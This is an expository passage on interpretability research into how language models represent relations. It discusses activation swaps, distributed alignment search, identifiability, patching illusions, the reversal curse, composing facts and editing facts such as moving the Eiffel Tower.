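The results varied widely by category. At the normal strength, swaps between countries worked in 42 of 48 trials, and swaps between number words worked in none. When a swap failed, the model usually gave the correct answer for the original subject. Swaps failed most often when the original concept was barely present along its lens direction before the swap. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small numbers in some other way, or that its representation of a number may not line up with the direction for the number's name. A failed swap is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use a relation.

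The country results show that the model uses one representation of a country to answer several questions about it. The China direction can't just contain "Beijing", because the same swap also gave the right language and continent. Something else must select the answer that fits the question. The experiment doesn't show what that is, or whether the same component selects the capital for every country. Gurnee and colleagues say that the lens treats its contents as a loose collection of concepts. It might show "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how the model connects them.

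The lens works only for concepts whose names are a single token. For longer names, the team derived a direction from the model's activations just before it would output the name. When they asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, replacing the Tchaikovsky direction with the Beethoven direction changed the answer from "Russian" to "German". The reverse swap, on a question about Beethoven, changed the answer from "German" to "Russian".

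They also compared the lens with a more ordinary way of finding a concept. For each intermediate concept in 90 two-step questions, they averaged the activations on other prompts that implied the same concept and subtracted the average over all the concepts. They then split the resulting direction into a part made from 25 lens directions and a remainder. Swapping only the lens part changed the answer to the required one in 61% of trials, although that part accounted for 10–15% of the direction's variance. Swapping the remainder worked in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when they stopped it from affecting the lens part in later layers. Most of what a probe detects about a concept may therefore have little to do with how the model uses that concept in a particular task.

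Tasks that need the same information can also depend on different copies of it. Given a passage in Spanish, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could name the language, a famous author who wrote in it, and Spain's currency before the euro. After an intervention swapped Spanish for French, it named Victor Hugo and the franc. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked, and it still detected when a French sentence interrupted the text. The same pattern held across eight passages.

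Unlike the nurse's job, these tasks depend on the swapped information, so their resistance to the swap is informative. The model must have kept another representation of Spanish that the swap didn't reach. An experiment that tested only continuation could have led researchers to conclude that the lens direction has no use.

### Learning where to intervene

To swap France for China, researchers need a direction for each country, which the lens provides. Where to look for "is a kind of" is less clear, because the relation might not have a convenient name in the vocabulary. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search (DAS), which starts from a hypothesis about the steps of a computation and learns which part of the activations best fits one of them.

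Suppose a model reads "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" "Daxable" is an invented word, so the model can't have learned in training which animals are daxable. The hypothesis is that the model works out whether robins are a kind of bird, and answers "Yes" if they are. DAS looks for a part of the activations that encodes whether robins are a kind of bird.

Suppose an activation has just two numbers, (3, 4) for the question about robins and (−4, 3) for the same question about orchids. Neither number carries the result on its own, but we can rotate the axes so that one coordinate does. Measured along the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), the robin activation is (5, 0) and the orchid activation is (0, 5). Suppose the first direction encodes whether the second thing is a kind of the first, and the second direction encodes everything else.

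To test this, the researcher copies only the first of these readings from the robin question (the source) into the orchid question (the base). This gives (5, 5) along the new directions, or (−1, 7) in the original numbers. If the hypothesis is right, the model should now answer "Yes" about orchids. DAS trains the rotation so that swaps like this one produce the expected answers as often as possible.

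Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of new pairs of questions for which the swap gives the expected answer. Here are four invented results, all for questions that begin with birds:

| Base | Source | Expected answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| orchids | robins | Yes | Yes |
| robins | cabinets | No | No |
| eagles | penguins | Yes | Yes |
| bees | penguins | Yes | No |

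Three of the four answers are as expected, so the IIA is 0.75. The pair of eagles and penguins is a weak test, because the answer should be "Yes" before and after the swap. If half the questions are about members of the category, about half of all pairs are like this, and an intervention that did nothing would score about 0.5.

DAS uses the expected answers to learn where to intervene, so, like a flexible probe, it can find a match that reflects its own training more than the model. Several hypotheses may also fit the same activations, which means a high IIA supports a hypothesis without ruling out the others.

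### Does a new property pass from birds to robins?

Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, used DAS to study questions like the one about robins. When people learn that birds have some unfamiliar property, they tend to infer that robins have it too, which psychologists call property inheritance. People may infer this because they have stored the fact that robins are birds, or because robins seem similar to birds in general. Both explanations predict "Yes" for robins and "No" for cabinets.

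To separate them, the researchers needed members that are unlike their category and non-members that resemble it. They collected 2,016 true pairs, such as (bird, robin), from a database of everyday objects and added an equal number of false pairs. Half of the false pairs used the objects most similar to the category, and half used the least similar. The researchers measured similarity both by how words occur in text and by which of three objects people picked as the odd one out. By the second measure, bees (0.92) are more similar to birds than penguins are (0.82).

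The four models tested had 2 to 9 billion parameters. Taxonomic sensitivity is the share of questions on which a model favours "Yes" for members and "No" for non-members. The models scored 0.84 to 0.90 on the questions built with the text-based measure and 0.79 to 0.85 on those built with people's choices, compared with 0.5 by chance.

Chance is a rather low baseline, however. A model could score 0.75 by answering "Yes" to anything fairly similar to the category, if that included every member and the more similar half of the non-members. It would be right about all the members, which make up half the questions, and about half of the non-members. The lowest scores are not far above 0.75.

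In a control where the question asked about a different property from the one in the premise, the models favoured "No" 83% to 98% of the time. So they weren't simply favouring "Yes" whenever two related nouns appeared together.

The models' preference for "Yes" also rose with similarity. The rank correlation was 0.26 to 0.42 for the text-based measure of similarity and 0.59 to 0.68 for the measure based on people's choices. Some of this correlation would appear even in a model that used only categories, because members are usually more similar to their category than non-members are. But among both members and non-members, the models favoured "Yes" more strongly for similar items than for dissimilar ones, which categories alone can't explain. On average, the models still leaned towards "Yes" for dissimilar members and "No" for similar non-members, except that Llama 3 8B leaned towards "Yes"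 for similar non-members when the researchers used people's choices.

### Separating kinds from similarity

The alignment experiments targeted the step "B is a kind of A". Swaps at the first noun worked poorly, as expected, because these models process text from left to right and haven't yet reached the second noun. Swaps worked best around the last token of the second noun, at about layer 10 in Mistral 7B and layers 10 to 20 in Gemma 2 9B. As a control, the researchers replaced "Yes" and "No" with the unrelated words "chart" and "view" and trained DAS again. The scores were always lower, so DAS wasn't just learning an arbitrary link between activations and words.

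They then tested whether the part of the activations that DAS found carries category membership or similarity. They trained DAS on the full mixture of questions but scored it only on the hard cases, which were dissimilar members and similar non-members. The table gives the best IIA at any layer and token, using similarity based on people's choices.

| Model | Taxonomic sensitivity | Correlation with similarity | IIA, full mixture | IIA, hard cases |
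|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

With the text-based measure, scores fell much less, from 0.86–0.90 to 0.81–0.85. In another experiment, Rodriguez and colleagues trained DAS only on similar members and dissimilar non-members, so that either membership or similarity could explain the training data. Scores dropped substantially on the hard cases in every model, so DAS had mostly found similarity. They conclude that membership and similarity are entangled in the models' representations.

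An intervention that transferred only similarity could look like a successful test of "is a kind of". Copying the robin reading into the orchid question would still give "Yes", and copying the cabinet reading into the robin question would still give "No". Only cases like bees and penguins would reveal the difference, because a reading of pure similarity would usually give the wrong answer on them and score well below 0.5. The actual scores of 0.63 and above show that the models use something about categories beyond these measures of similarity.

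It is harder to say how far membership and similarity are entangled. The models' own answers are probably less accurate on the hard cases, since similarity explains many of their errors, and that alone could lower the IIA there. DAS may also have found a place where the model has already combined separate information about membership and similarity, in which case an earlier layer could contain a cleaner representation of membership. To find out, researchers could look for a part of the activations that, when altered, changes the answer to "Are penguins birds?" without changing how similar the model treats penguins and birds as being.

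Similarity also affects how people reason about categories. In 1998 the psychologist Steven Sloman reported that people were more willing to extend a new property from birds to robins than from birds to penguins, even though they agreed that both are birds. He suggested that people may be judging similarity instead of consulting a stored hierarchy. Since people can know that penguins are birds and still be influenced by similarity, a model's sensitivity to similarity isn't enough to show that it lacks this knowledge.

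The models' caution about penguins may be sensible. Like "mammals don't lay eggs", "birds are daxable" may allow for exceptions, and penguins are a likely one. "Every bird is daxable" would allow none, so a model or a person who still hesitated over penguins would be making a mistake. But bees aren't birds on either wording, so exceptions can't justify the models' greater willingness to say "Yes" to similar non-members. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that Sloman never tested people on such cases. People might use categories to decide whether a property carries over at all, and similarity to decide how confident to be. If so, they would firmly reject bees, and the models' greater willingness to accept them would differ from human reasoning.

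## Can the same evidence fit more than one account of the mechanism?

In the experiments on birds and robins, either category membership or similarity could explain many of the successful swaps. An intervention can rule out some accounts of how a model works and still leave several standing. For example, a model that names every country's capital correctly might work in any of these ways:

- Separate answers: it stores one response for each country.
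- Country first: it recalls cities associated with the country, then picks out the capital.
- Capitals first: it starts from all the capitals it knows, then picks out the one that belongs to the country.

Suppose researchers remove one component, and the model then gets every capital wrong but still names the currencies. The capitals wouldn't all fail together if they were stored separately throughout the model, but they would if that component held a list of them. The result also fits the country-first and capitals-first accounts, since either mechanism could depend on the component.

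Identifiability is the question of whether the available evidence rules out every answer but one, or every answer outside a stated class. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use the term "equivalence class" for a set of answers that can't be distinguished using the evidence. Researchers can still make a claim when several answers remain, as long as the claim is true under all of them. If only the country-first and capitals-first accounts remained, researchers wouldn't know the order of the steps, but they could still say that one mechanism serves every country. They couldn't say this if the stored-list account also remained.

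### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. The first, association, is about whether two things go together. The second, intervention, is about what happens when someone changes one of them. Counterfactuals, the third, concern what would have happened in a single case if something had been different. Evidence at one level isn't enough to answer a question at a higher level.

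Joshi and colleagues apply these levels to interpretability. The table shows how they apply to the claim that a model computes "is the capital of" at layer 12.

| Evidence | Level | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probe reads "Paris" from layer 12 when the question is about France | Association | The capital is decodable at layer 12 | Whether the model uses it |
| Moving layer 12 activations from French to Italian questions usually changes the answer to "Paris" | Intervention | Changing layer 12 changes the answer on questions like these | Whether the model has other routes to the answer |
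| In one run about France, the answer would have been "Rome" if layer 12 had had its Italian value | Counterfactual | Layer 12 made this difference in that run | Whether the same holds for other questions |

All three could be true even if layer 12 only passes on a capital that layer 8 had already computed. To show that layer 12 computes the relation, researchers would also have to show that it receives the country and turns it into the capital.

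According to Joshi and colleagues, answering a counterfactual question takes three steps. The researcher works out what else produced the answer in the actual run, changes the activation, and derives the new answer with everything else kept the same. They argue that ordinary patching does only the second step. But a language model is an easier case than most, because a researcher can repeat a run with the same weights and prompt and change one activation. This shows what the altered network would output, but not what the model would have output if it had processed the question as being about Italy, because the Italian activation may differ from the French one in other ways too. Joshi and colleagues leave open when patching a transformer answers a counterfactual question.

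Patching can show that an activation is enough to produce an answer without showing that it is necessary. If a model can reach "Paris" by either of two routes, removing one doesn't change the answer. A researcher who removed them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

### Do published claims go beyond their evidence?

Joshi and colleagues compare the conclusions that researchers would like to draw from common methods with what those methods establish:

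| Method | Conclusion | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | The features match a unique set of concepts | A few features at a time can rebuild the activations |
| Automatic labelling | The feature stands for the concept in its label | The label predicts which new texts activate the feature |
| Circuit discovery | This circuit is a key cause of the behaviour | Removing the circuit changes the behaviour on the tested prompts |
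| Steering | The model represents the concept with this direction | Adding the direction changes the output |

They also examined 186 claims from 50 papers to see how often published wording goes this far. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the level of each claim's method and the level its wording implied. Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 53.5% (95% confidence interval about 44% to 63%) could be read as stronger than their evidence. For 12.4%, the wording implied a level two above that of the method.

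These figures depend heavily on how the rating scheme classifies a few common words. It puts "mediates" at the level of intervention, and "encodes", "represents" and "the circuit" at the level of counterfactuals. If researchers trained a probe and wrote that a model "encodes" or "may encode" capitals, the claim counted as two levels too high, even if they meant only that capitals are decodable. When the team accepted 12 claims whose gap came only from these conventions, the share fell to 47.0%. Seven language models, including the original one, repeated the ratings, and their agreement on the size of the gap was 0.56, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the result as evidence that the findings are unreliable, but it does show that a reader often can't tell from a word like "represents" which claim the researchers are making.

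Lin and Liu (2026), in another *Position* paper, propose that researchers who make causal claims should list the assumptions behind them, as economists do. For a patching experiment on capitals, the list might include:

- the patched components cover every route to the answer
- the patch doesn't activate a route that the model normally leaves unused
- the score for "Paris" is a good measure of whether the model has chosen the capital.

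A large patching effect doesn't test any of these assumptions. Under the proposal, researchers would test at least one and explain how their conclusion would change if that assumption were false.

Lin and Liu support the proposal with a small audit. One person coded ten papers that the team had picked deliberately and found that none had a section on these assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Two people then coded 30 papers from their abstracts and basic details. Lin and Liu report that none of the 30 had a dedicated section either, but an abstract isn't enough to tell whether the full paper has one. Between 19 and 26 of the 30 gave a performance score in place of the assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements. The coders' agreement about whether papers disclosed assumptions was only 0.26 on a scale where chance is 0. Lin and Liu say the audit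 can't estimate how common the problem is, and their argument for listing assumptions doesn't depend on such an estimate.

### One small network, thousands of explanations

Nobody can check every possible explanation of a large model, so Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with only two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1.

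| A, B | At least one | Not both | Only A | Only B | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two algorithms can compute the XOR of inputs A and B in different steps. One checks whether at least one input is true and whether they are not both true, and outputs 1 if both checks pass. The other checks whether only A is true and whether only B is true, and outputs 1 if either check passes.

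The researchers first looked for circuits by running every possible part of the network on its own, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logical steps that matched the neurons in each circuit and found about 536 interpretations per circuit on average. They also started from the two algorithms and searched for groups of neurons whose activations matched the steps. This search found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm, with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1, meaning that every swap worked as predicted.

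Some of the 85 circuits may differ only in connections that have no effect, so that count probably overstates the disagreement. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they support two algorithms with different steps. However, XOR has only four combinations of inputs, which gives researchers far fewer ways to tell algorithms apart than a relation with two hundred countries would.

It isn't clear whether the problem gets better or worse in large models. When the team widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations from the circuit search rose from 38 to 910,000. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. But training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four operations, so the many tasks language models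 learn might reduce it too. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are very different from language models, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why it would.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory mechanisms for the same behaviour. A third paper later concluded that both were partly right, and that their results could not be compared directly because their methods differed.

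### Matching any algorithm to any network

The rotation in distributed alignment search (DAS) is a simple kind of map between a model's activations and an algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be as complicated as researchers like, any algorithm can be made to fit any network that does the task, under fairly mild assumptions. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that for each possible answer, every layer has some activation that leads to it.

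An invented network that stores separate answers shows how this can happen. Suppose that its activation is a single number for each question:

| Question | Activation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | 0.13 | Paris |
| Capital of Italy | 0.57 | Rome |
| Currency of France | 0.82 | euro |

These numbers don't separate the country from the relation, but a complicated map can contain a list in which 0.13 means "France, capital" and 0.57 means "Italy, capital". To swap in Italy, the map looks up 0.13, changes "France" to "Italy", and returns 0.57. The network then answers "Rome". With a long enough list, every such swap would succeed and the IIA would be 1, even though only the map separates country from relation. Newman's objection to matching structures also arises from too much freedom in choosing the match.

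Sutter and colleagues found such maps in practice. In their task, a model reads text like "Ann and Bo went out. Bo gave a drink to" and has to answer "Ann". The algorithm they tested works out the order of the names and then picks the one that isn't repeated. With a small neural network as the map, the algorithm fitted Pythia language models with random weights almost perfectly, although those models can't do the task. The scores came from examples that weren't used to train the map, so testing a map on new examples of the same kind isn't enough to expose the problem.

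However, in the largest model tested (410 million parameters), linear maps came close to a perfect fit only after full training. A complex map with eight layers fitted at every stage of training, while maps with one or two layers fitted only later. The results from the simpler maps therefore show that training did change something.

According to Sutter and colleagues, a linear map could miss a step that the model represents nonlinearly, while a more flexible map could carry out the step itself. Researchers who use probes face the same dilemma, and they never agreed on how complex a probe should be.

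### Can a patch create the effect it seems to find?

Even patching along a single direction can mislead, because the patch can change an answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*).

Suppose the activation in one part of a model has two numbers. The first is 1 for France and −1 for Italy, but no later component uses it. The second is 0 for both countries, although later layers do use it, and a positive value would make "Paris" more likely. The model must therefore use information from somewhere else to choose between Paris and Rome.

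France = (1, 0), Italy = (−1, 0)

Now suppose that a researcher patches from France into Italy along the direction (0.71, 0.71). France reads 0.71 along this direction and Italy reads −0.71, so the patch adds 1.42 times the direction, which is about (1, 1):

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second number is now positive, and the model is more likely to output "Paris". Patching either number on its own would have had no effect. The difference between the countries came from a number that doesn't affect the model's output, and the patch transferred it to one that is normally zero.

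Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction like this in GPT-2, on the same kind of task as the sentence about Ann and Bo. The direction was in a feed-forward layer that earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing to the task. They found the same effect in factual recall. They also showed that patching can succeed on the first task without this problem. For a direction in the residual stream, they measured the change in the answer and also ran experiments on the direction's role in the model's computation.

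In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of DAS, objected to calling such effects illusions. Makelov and colleagues had tested for them by removing the part of a direction that later layers ignore and checking whether the patch still worked. Wu and colleagues showed that a sound direction can fail this test. In their example, a tiny network copies a number from input to output through one hidden unit. Replacing 1 with 5 in that unit correctly changes the output to 5. After the removal, the same patch gives only 1.8, so the unit fails the test even though it carries the number.

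Wu and colleagues also questioned the evidence from GPT-2. Patching along the directions in its feed-forward layers gave the required answer at most 4.2% of the time, while the unpatched model gets 91.6% of the questions right. They thought such a low success rate meant the search had failed to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how far the patches shifted the scores of the two names.

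The reply shows that the test for these effects is unreliable, but the worry still applies to claims about knowledge. In the France and Italy example, the patch shows that someone could use this route to change the answer, but the model doesn't use it to choose a capital when nobody intervenes.

One way to avoid the problem is to choose directions without looking at their effect on the answer. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divides the activations into parts that vary as independently as possible. In the example, the reading is 0.71 for France and −0.71 for Italy along both (0.71, 0.71) and the perpendicular direction (0.71, −0.71). Each reading determines the other, so this method would not split the activations along these two directions. It also works on the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues think such effects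 are less likely.

### What would rule out the rival accounts?

If researchers use only linear maps, a map has much less room to contain its own list of countries. This restriction can support a claim about knowledge if the model represents the relevant information linearly. Researchers can partly check the restriction by fitting the same kind of map to a model with random weights. The same control also exposed the weakness of readable SAE features. If the map fits only the trained model, it probably reflects something the model learned, but this doesn't show which algorithm the model uses. In the XOR network, both algorithms fitted groups of neurons perfectly without any trained map.

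Prediction on new inputs helps when the rival accounts predict different results. If a map learned from European countries also works for Peru, it can't have relied on an entry for Peru, but the model might still have one. To rule that out, researchers could write an invented capital into the model's representation of Peru, as Ravfogel and colleagues did with new facts in their small transformers. A general mechanism should read the new capital, whereas a stored list would still give "Lima" or fail. Predictions like this support a claim about tacit knowledge. Correctly predicting that the unaltered model will answer "Lima" supports only a claim about its behaviour, because every account predicts that answer.

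Combining several methods also helps, provided that they don't share the same weakness. A probe and DAS both learn from researcher-supplied labels, so both might mistake similarity for "is a kind of". Agreement between DAS and a method that doesn't use the labels would be more convincing. Méloux and colleagues also suggest requiring an explanation to account for what it leaves out. For a circuit that names capitals, researchers would have to show that the rest of the model makes no difference to the answer, which would distinguish a circuit that *can* name capitals from the one the model relies on. Such evidence bears directly on what the model knows, unlike a preference for the smallest circuit. Simplicity also didn't single out one explanation in Méloux and colleagues' experiments.

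A less demanding reply is that an explanation can be useful without being the only one. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which start from different quantities and make the same predictions. Similarly, Neel Nanda and others propose judging interpretability by its success on practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task carries over to other situations only if the test has ruled out explanations that would work on that task but fail elsewhere.

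This reply can justify using an explanation to predict or control a model under the conditions researchers have tested. Reliable prediction may also be enough to attribute knowledge to the model on Dennett's view, but not on Davies's, because an account in which the model stores each answer separately could predict the same answers as one in which it uses a general mechanism.

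## Does the knowledge carry over to reversed, chained and edited facts?

A model that stores every capital separately and a model with one general mechanism should differ on questions that go beyond what they learned, because someone who grasps a relation can work out more than the instances they have met. The relation's formal properties suggest which questions to ask:

| Test | What the model has learned | What it should be able to answer |
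|---|---|---|
| Inverse | The capital of France is Paris | Which country has Paris as its capital? |
| Transitivity | A whippet is a dog, and a dog is an animal | Is a whippet an animal? |
| New member | Robins have sesamoid bones, and sparrows are birds too | Do sparrows probably have them? |
| Change | Someone has moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome | Which country is it in now? |

Models often pass these tests when the facts are in the prompt and fail them when the facts come from training.

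### The reversal curse

A fair test of reversal needs a valid inverse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two sides of "A is B" doesn't always produce one. For example, "A dog is an animal" doesn't imply "An animal is a dog".

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, avoided this problem with descriptions that fit only one person. They invented celebrities and fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", each in 30 wordings. For some celebrities the name always came first, and for others the description did. They then asked the largest model new questions in both orders:

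| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the model had seen the name before the description in training and was then given the description and asked for the name, it was no more likely to give the right name than a random one. Changing the model's size didn't help, nor did using a larger dataset or adding training examples that stated facts about other celebrities in both orders.

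The researchers also asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, about real celebrities. It named a parent 79% of the time, including Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. When asked for the child of each parent it had named, it succeeded for only 33%, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success. GPT-4's training data isn't public, so this is weaker evidence than the test with invented celebrities. But texts about famous people probably mention "Tom Cruise's mother" far more often than "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son".

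Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, report that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens. They attribute this to how rarely most facts appear. In experiments from 2026, current small models still scored close to zero on reversed facts after ordinary fine-tuning.

GPT-4 easily infers "B is A" when "A is B" is in the prompt, so the models don't lack the logic needed to reverse a fact. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) also found that models reversed facts better after reading them in the prompt than after being fine-tuned on them.

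### Why the reverse is missing

Suppose a model is just a table of scores, with a row for each name it can read and a column for each name it can output. Learning that Alice's husband is Bob raises the score in Alice's row and Bob's column. The question "Who is Bob's wife?" uses Bob's row, which hasn't changed. Berglund and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in real models. Training changes what the model stores about Alice so that it can predict Bob, but that step doesn't reward it for storing anything about Alice under Bob.

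If they are right, a model could learn that "husband" and "wife" are inverses and still have no route from Bob to Alice. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, tested the two separately. They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on texts about invented people. The texts gave relations in both directions for many people, but for others they said only that A is the father of B. The researchers could then ask two kinds of question:

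- "Who is the son of A?" requires the inverse relation, but still goes from A to B. With suitable training data, the models got over 95% of such questions right.
- "Who is the father of B?" uses the same relation as the text, but goes from B to A. Accuracy was far lower.

The same gap appeared for symmetric relations such as "friend", although they have no separate inverse to learn. The models had learned how "father" and "son" are related but failed when they had to recall the names in the opposite order.

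Models could also do well on stored facts and badly on facts in the prompt, or the reverse. Models trained on 2,000 small groups of people could infer missing facts about those people, but scored near zero when the prompt introduced new people. With 10,000 groups, they completed 95% of the inverses for new people. With 200,000, their accuracy on the stored people dropped below 5%, probably because the models were too small to remember so many names. Zhu and colleagues warn that the prompt test may be too easy, because after "A is the father of B. B is the son of", a model can succeed by picking the only other name.

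Some training methods do enable models to answer reversed questions. In masked training, a model fills in blanks anywhere in a sentence, so it sometimes has to predict the first name from the second. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained the older model BERT-Large this way, and it correctly answered 86.4% of reversed questions about invented celebrities. Gemma-3 4B, trained with a version of the method for models that read from left to right, correctly answered 45.0%. Both models scored 0% when training never blanked out the first name.

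They then asked whether the successful models had one record of each fact or two. They compared the activations just before the answer for a fact and its reverse, and found them far apart. In Gemma, a linear probe given the difference between two activations couldn't distinguish a fact and its reverse from two unrelated facts. They take this as evidence that the model stores the two directions separately. But the model is about to output "Bob" in one case and "Alice" in the other, so the activations might differ even if both answers came from one record. A more direct test would be to change the stored fact in one direction and see whether the reversed answer changes too.

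Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, found a remedy that doesn't put any reversed facts in the training data. They add sentences that lead from a name back to itself, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". A small table of scores, which leaves out the relation words, shows why this could work:

| Name the model reads | Score for Alice | Score for Bob |
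|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Bob | x | 1 |

The added sentences set the scores that link each name to itself, the original fact links Alice to Bob, and x is the missing reverse link. In a simplified one-layer transformer, training favours weights with a small nuclear norm, which is a measure of a matrix's size. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the square of this norm is:

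a² + b² + c² + d² + 2|ad − bc|

Without the added sentences, a and d are 0 and the square is 1 + x² + 2|x|, which is smallest when x = 0. With them, the square is 3 + x² + 2|1 − x|, which is smallest when x = 1. So the solution that stores the other three links with the smallest square also stores the reverse one. But the proof assumes that "husband" and "wife" already point in opposite directions in the model, which is part of the inverse relation.

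The method raised a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on reversed questions about 100 invented couples from zero to about 50%. Accuracy was nearly 100% for one-token names but 10% for three-token names, whereas a general grasp of marriage shouldn't depend on how many tokens a name has. The model also partly learned a shortcut that gives "Bob" as the wife of Bob.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, also trace the difficulty to names. When they gave each invented person a separate embedding, standard transformers learned to reverse new facts well, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98, where 1 means the right answer always came first. When each person instead had a first and a last name that they shared with others, accuracy was 0.0%.

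Wang and Sun suggest two causes. A transformer represents Bob in its early layers when it reads his name and in its late layers when it is about to output it, and nothing makes the two representations match. Learning about one person can also disturb what the model stores about another with a similar name. Let α and β be the activations inside a feed-forward block for two people, and let g₁ and g₂ be the changes that training calls for in their representations. The first person's representation actually changes in proportion to:

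(α · α)g₁ + (α · β)g₂

If α = (1, 1, 0) and β = (0, 1, 1), this is 2g₁ + g₂, so a third of the weight goes to a change meant for someone else. A design that predicts representations instead of words did learn to reverse facts, and it did better with a memory layer that keeps the representations of different people separate. Wang and Sun had to build the locations of these representations into their design, so it isn't a general solution. If they are right about ordinary models, researchers who find a Paris feature in an early layer and another in a late layer can't assume that the model treats them as one concept.

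### Chaining two facts

Transitivity and other kinds of chaining require a model to combine facts it has learned separately. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Boshi Wang and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on invented facts and compared two tasks. The composition task is to combine learned facts, such as that Ann's boss is Bo and that Bo lives in Lima, to work out where Ann's boss lives. The comparison task is to use the learned ages of two people, such as Ann and Bo, to work out who is older.

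The models learned to compose and compare facts only through grokking, in which a model starts to generalise long after it fits its training data perfectly. They could then combine familiar facts in new ways. If facts had appeared in training only on their own, never as part of a longer inference, the models could compare them but not compose them.

The circuits explain the difference. For composition, the early layers find that Ann's boss is Bo, and the later layers find where Bo lives. The later layers need their own copy of "Bo lives in Lima", and they learn one only if the fact was used as a second step in training. For comparison, the early layers look up both ages in parallel and the later layers compare them, so one copy of each fact is enough. When the researchers made the early and late layers share weights, composition improved. The original models had a general procedure for composition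 but could apply it to only some of the facts they knew.

Models also need more examples to learn composition than reversal. Zhu and colleagues trained models to infer that a father's father is a grandfather. The models' accuracy on new people was near zero after 50,000 training groups and 47.6% after 100,000.

Models can pass some tests of transitivity by association. A model that learns "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" may give "All X include Z" because both sentences contain Y. The same association would lead it to infer "Some X include Z" from "Some X include Y" and "Some Y include Z", but that inference is invalid. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* suggests that such patterns may explain why fine-tuned models did better than chance on syllogisms. Models that had the premises in the prompt did much better.

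Facts in the prompt aren't always easier to use, though. Wang and Sun gave models arithmetic problems with hundreds or thousands of facts, such as "X equals 5" and "X plus Y equals Z". Their specially designed model, which stored these facts in its weights, outscored two leading models of early 2025 that had all the facts in the prompt. Standard transformers that stored the facts in their weights failed.

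### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Editing a fact tests whether a model connects it to others. Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for where a model recalls a fact. They added noise to the subject's activations until the model no longer gave the answer, then restored the original activations one place at a time. Restoring those of the feed-forward blocks in the middle layers, at the subject's last token, had a large effect.

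They treated a matrix W in one of these blocks as a memory that turns a key k, which stands for the Eiffel Tower, into a value that helps to produce "Paris". To replace that value with v, which produces "Rome", a simplified form of their edit changes W to:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives v, and any key perpendicular to k gives the same value as before. The full method also adjusts for how keys vary in ordinary text, so that it disturbs other facts less. After the edit, the model should also answer other questions as if the tower were in Rome. Budding illustrates this with an edit that moves the tower to Berlin, after which the model says that a walk to it passes the Brandenburg Gate.

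The edit changes what the model retrieves for "Eiffel Tower" but leaves what it retrieves for "Rome" mostly unchanged, so we would expect it to fail in reverse, for example when someone asks which landmarks are in Rome. Berglund and colleagues note that Meng's team found that their edits worked in only one direction, and *Untying the Reversal Curse via Bidirectional Language Model Editing*, by Jun-Yu Ma and colleagues, reports the same failure.

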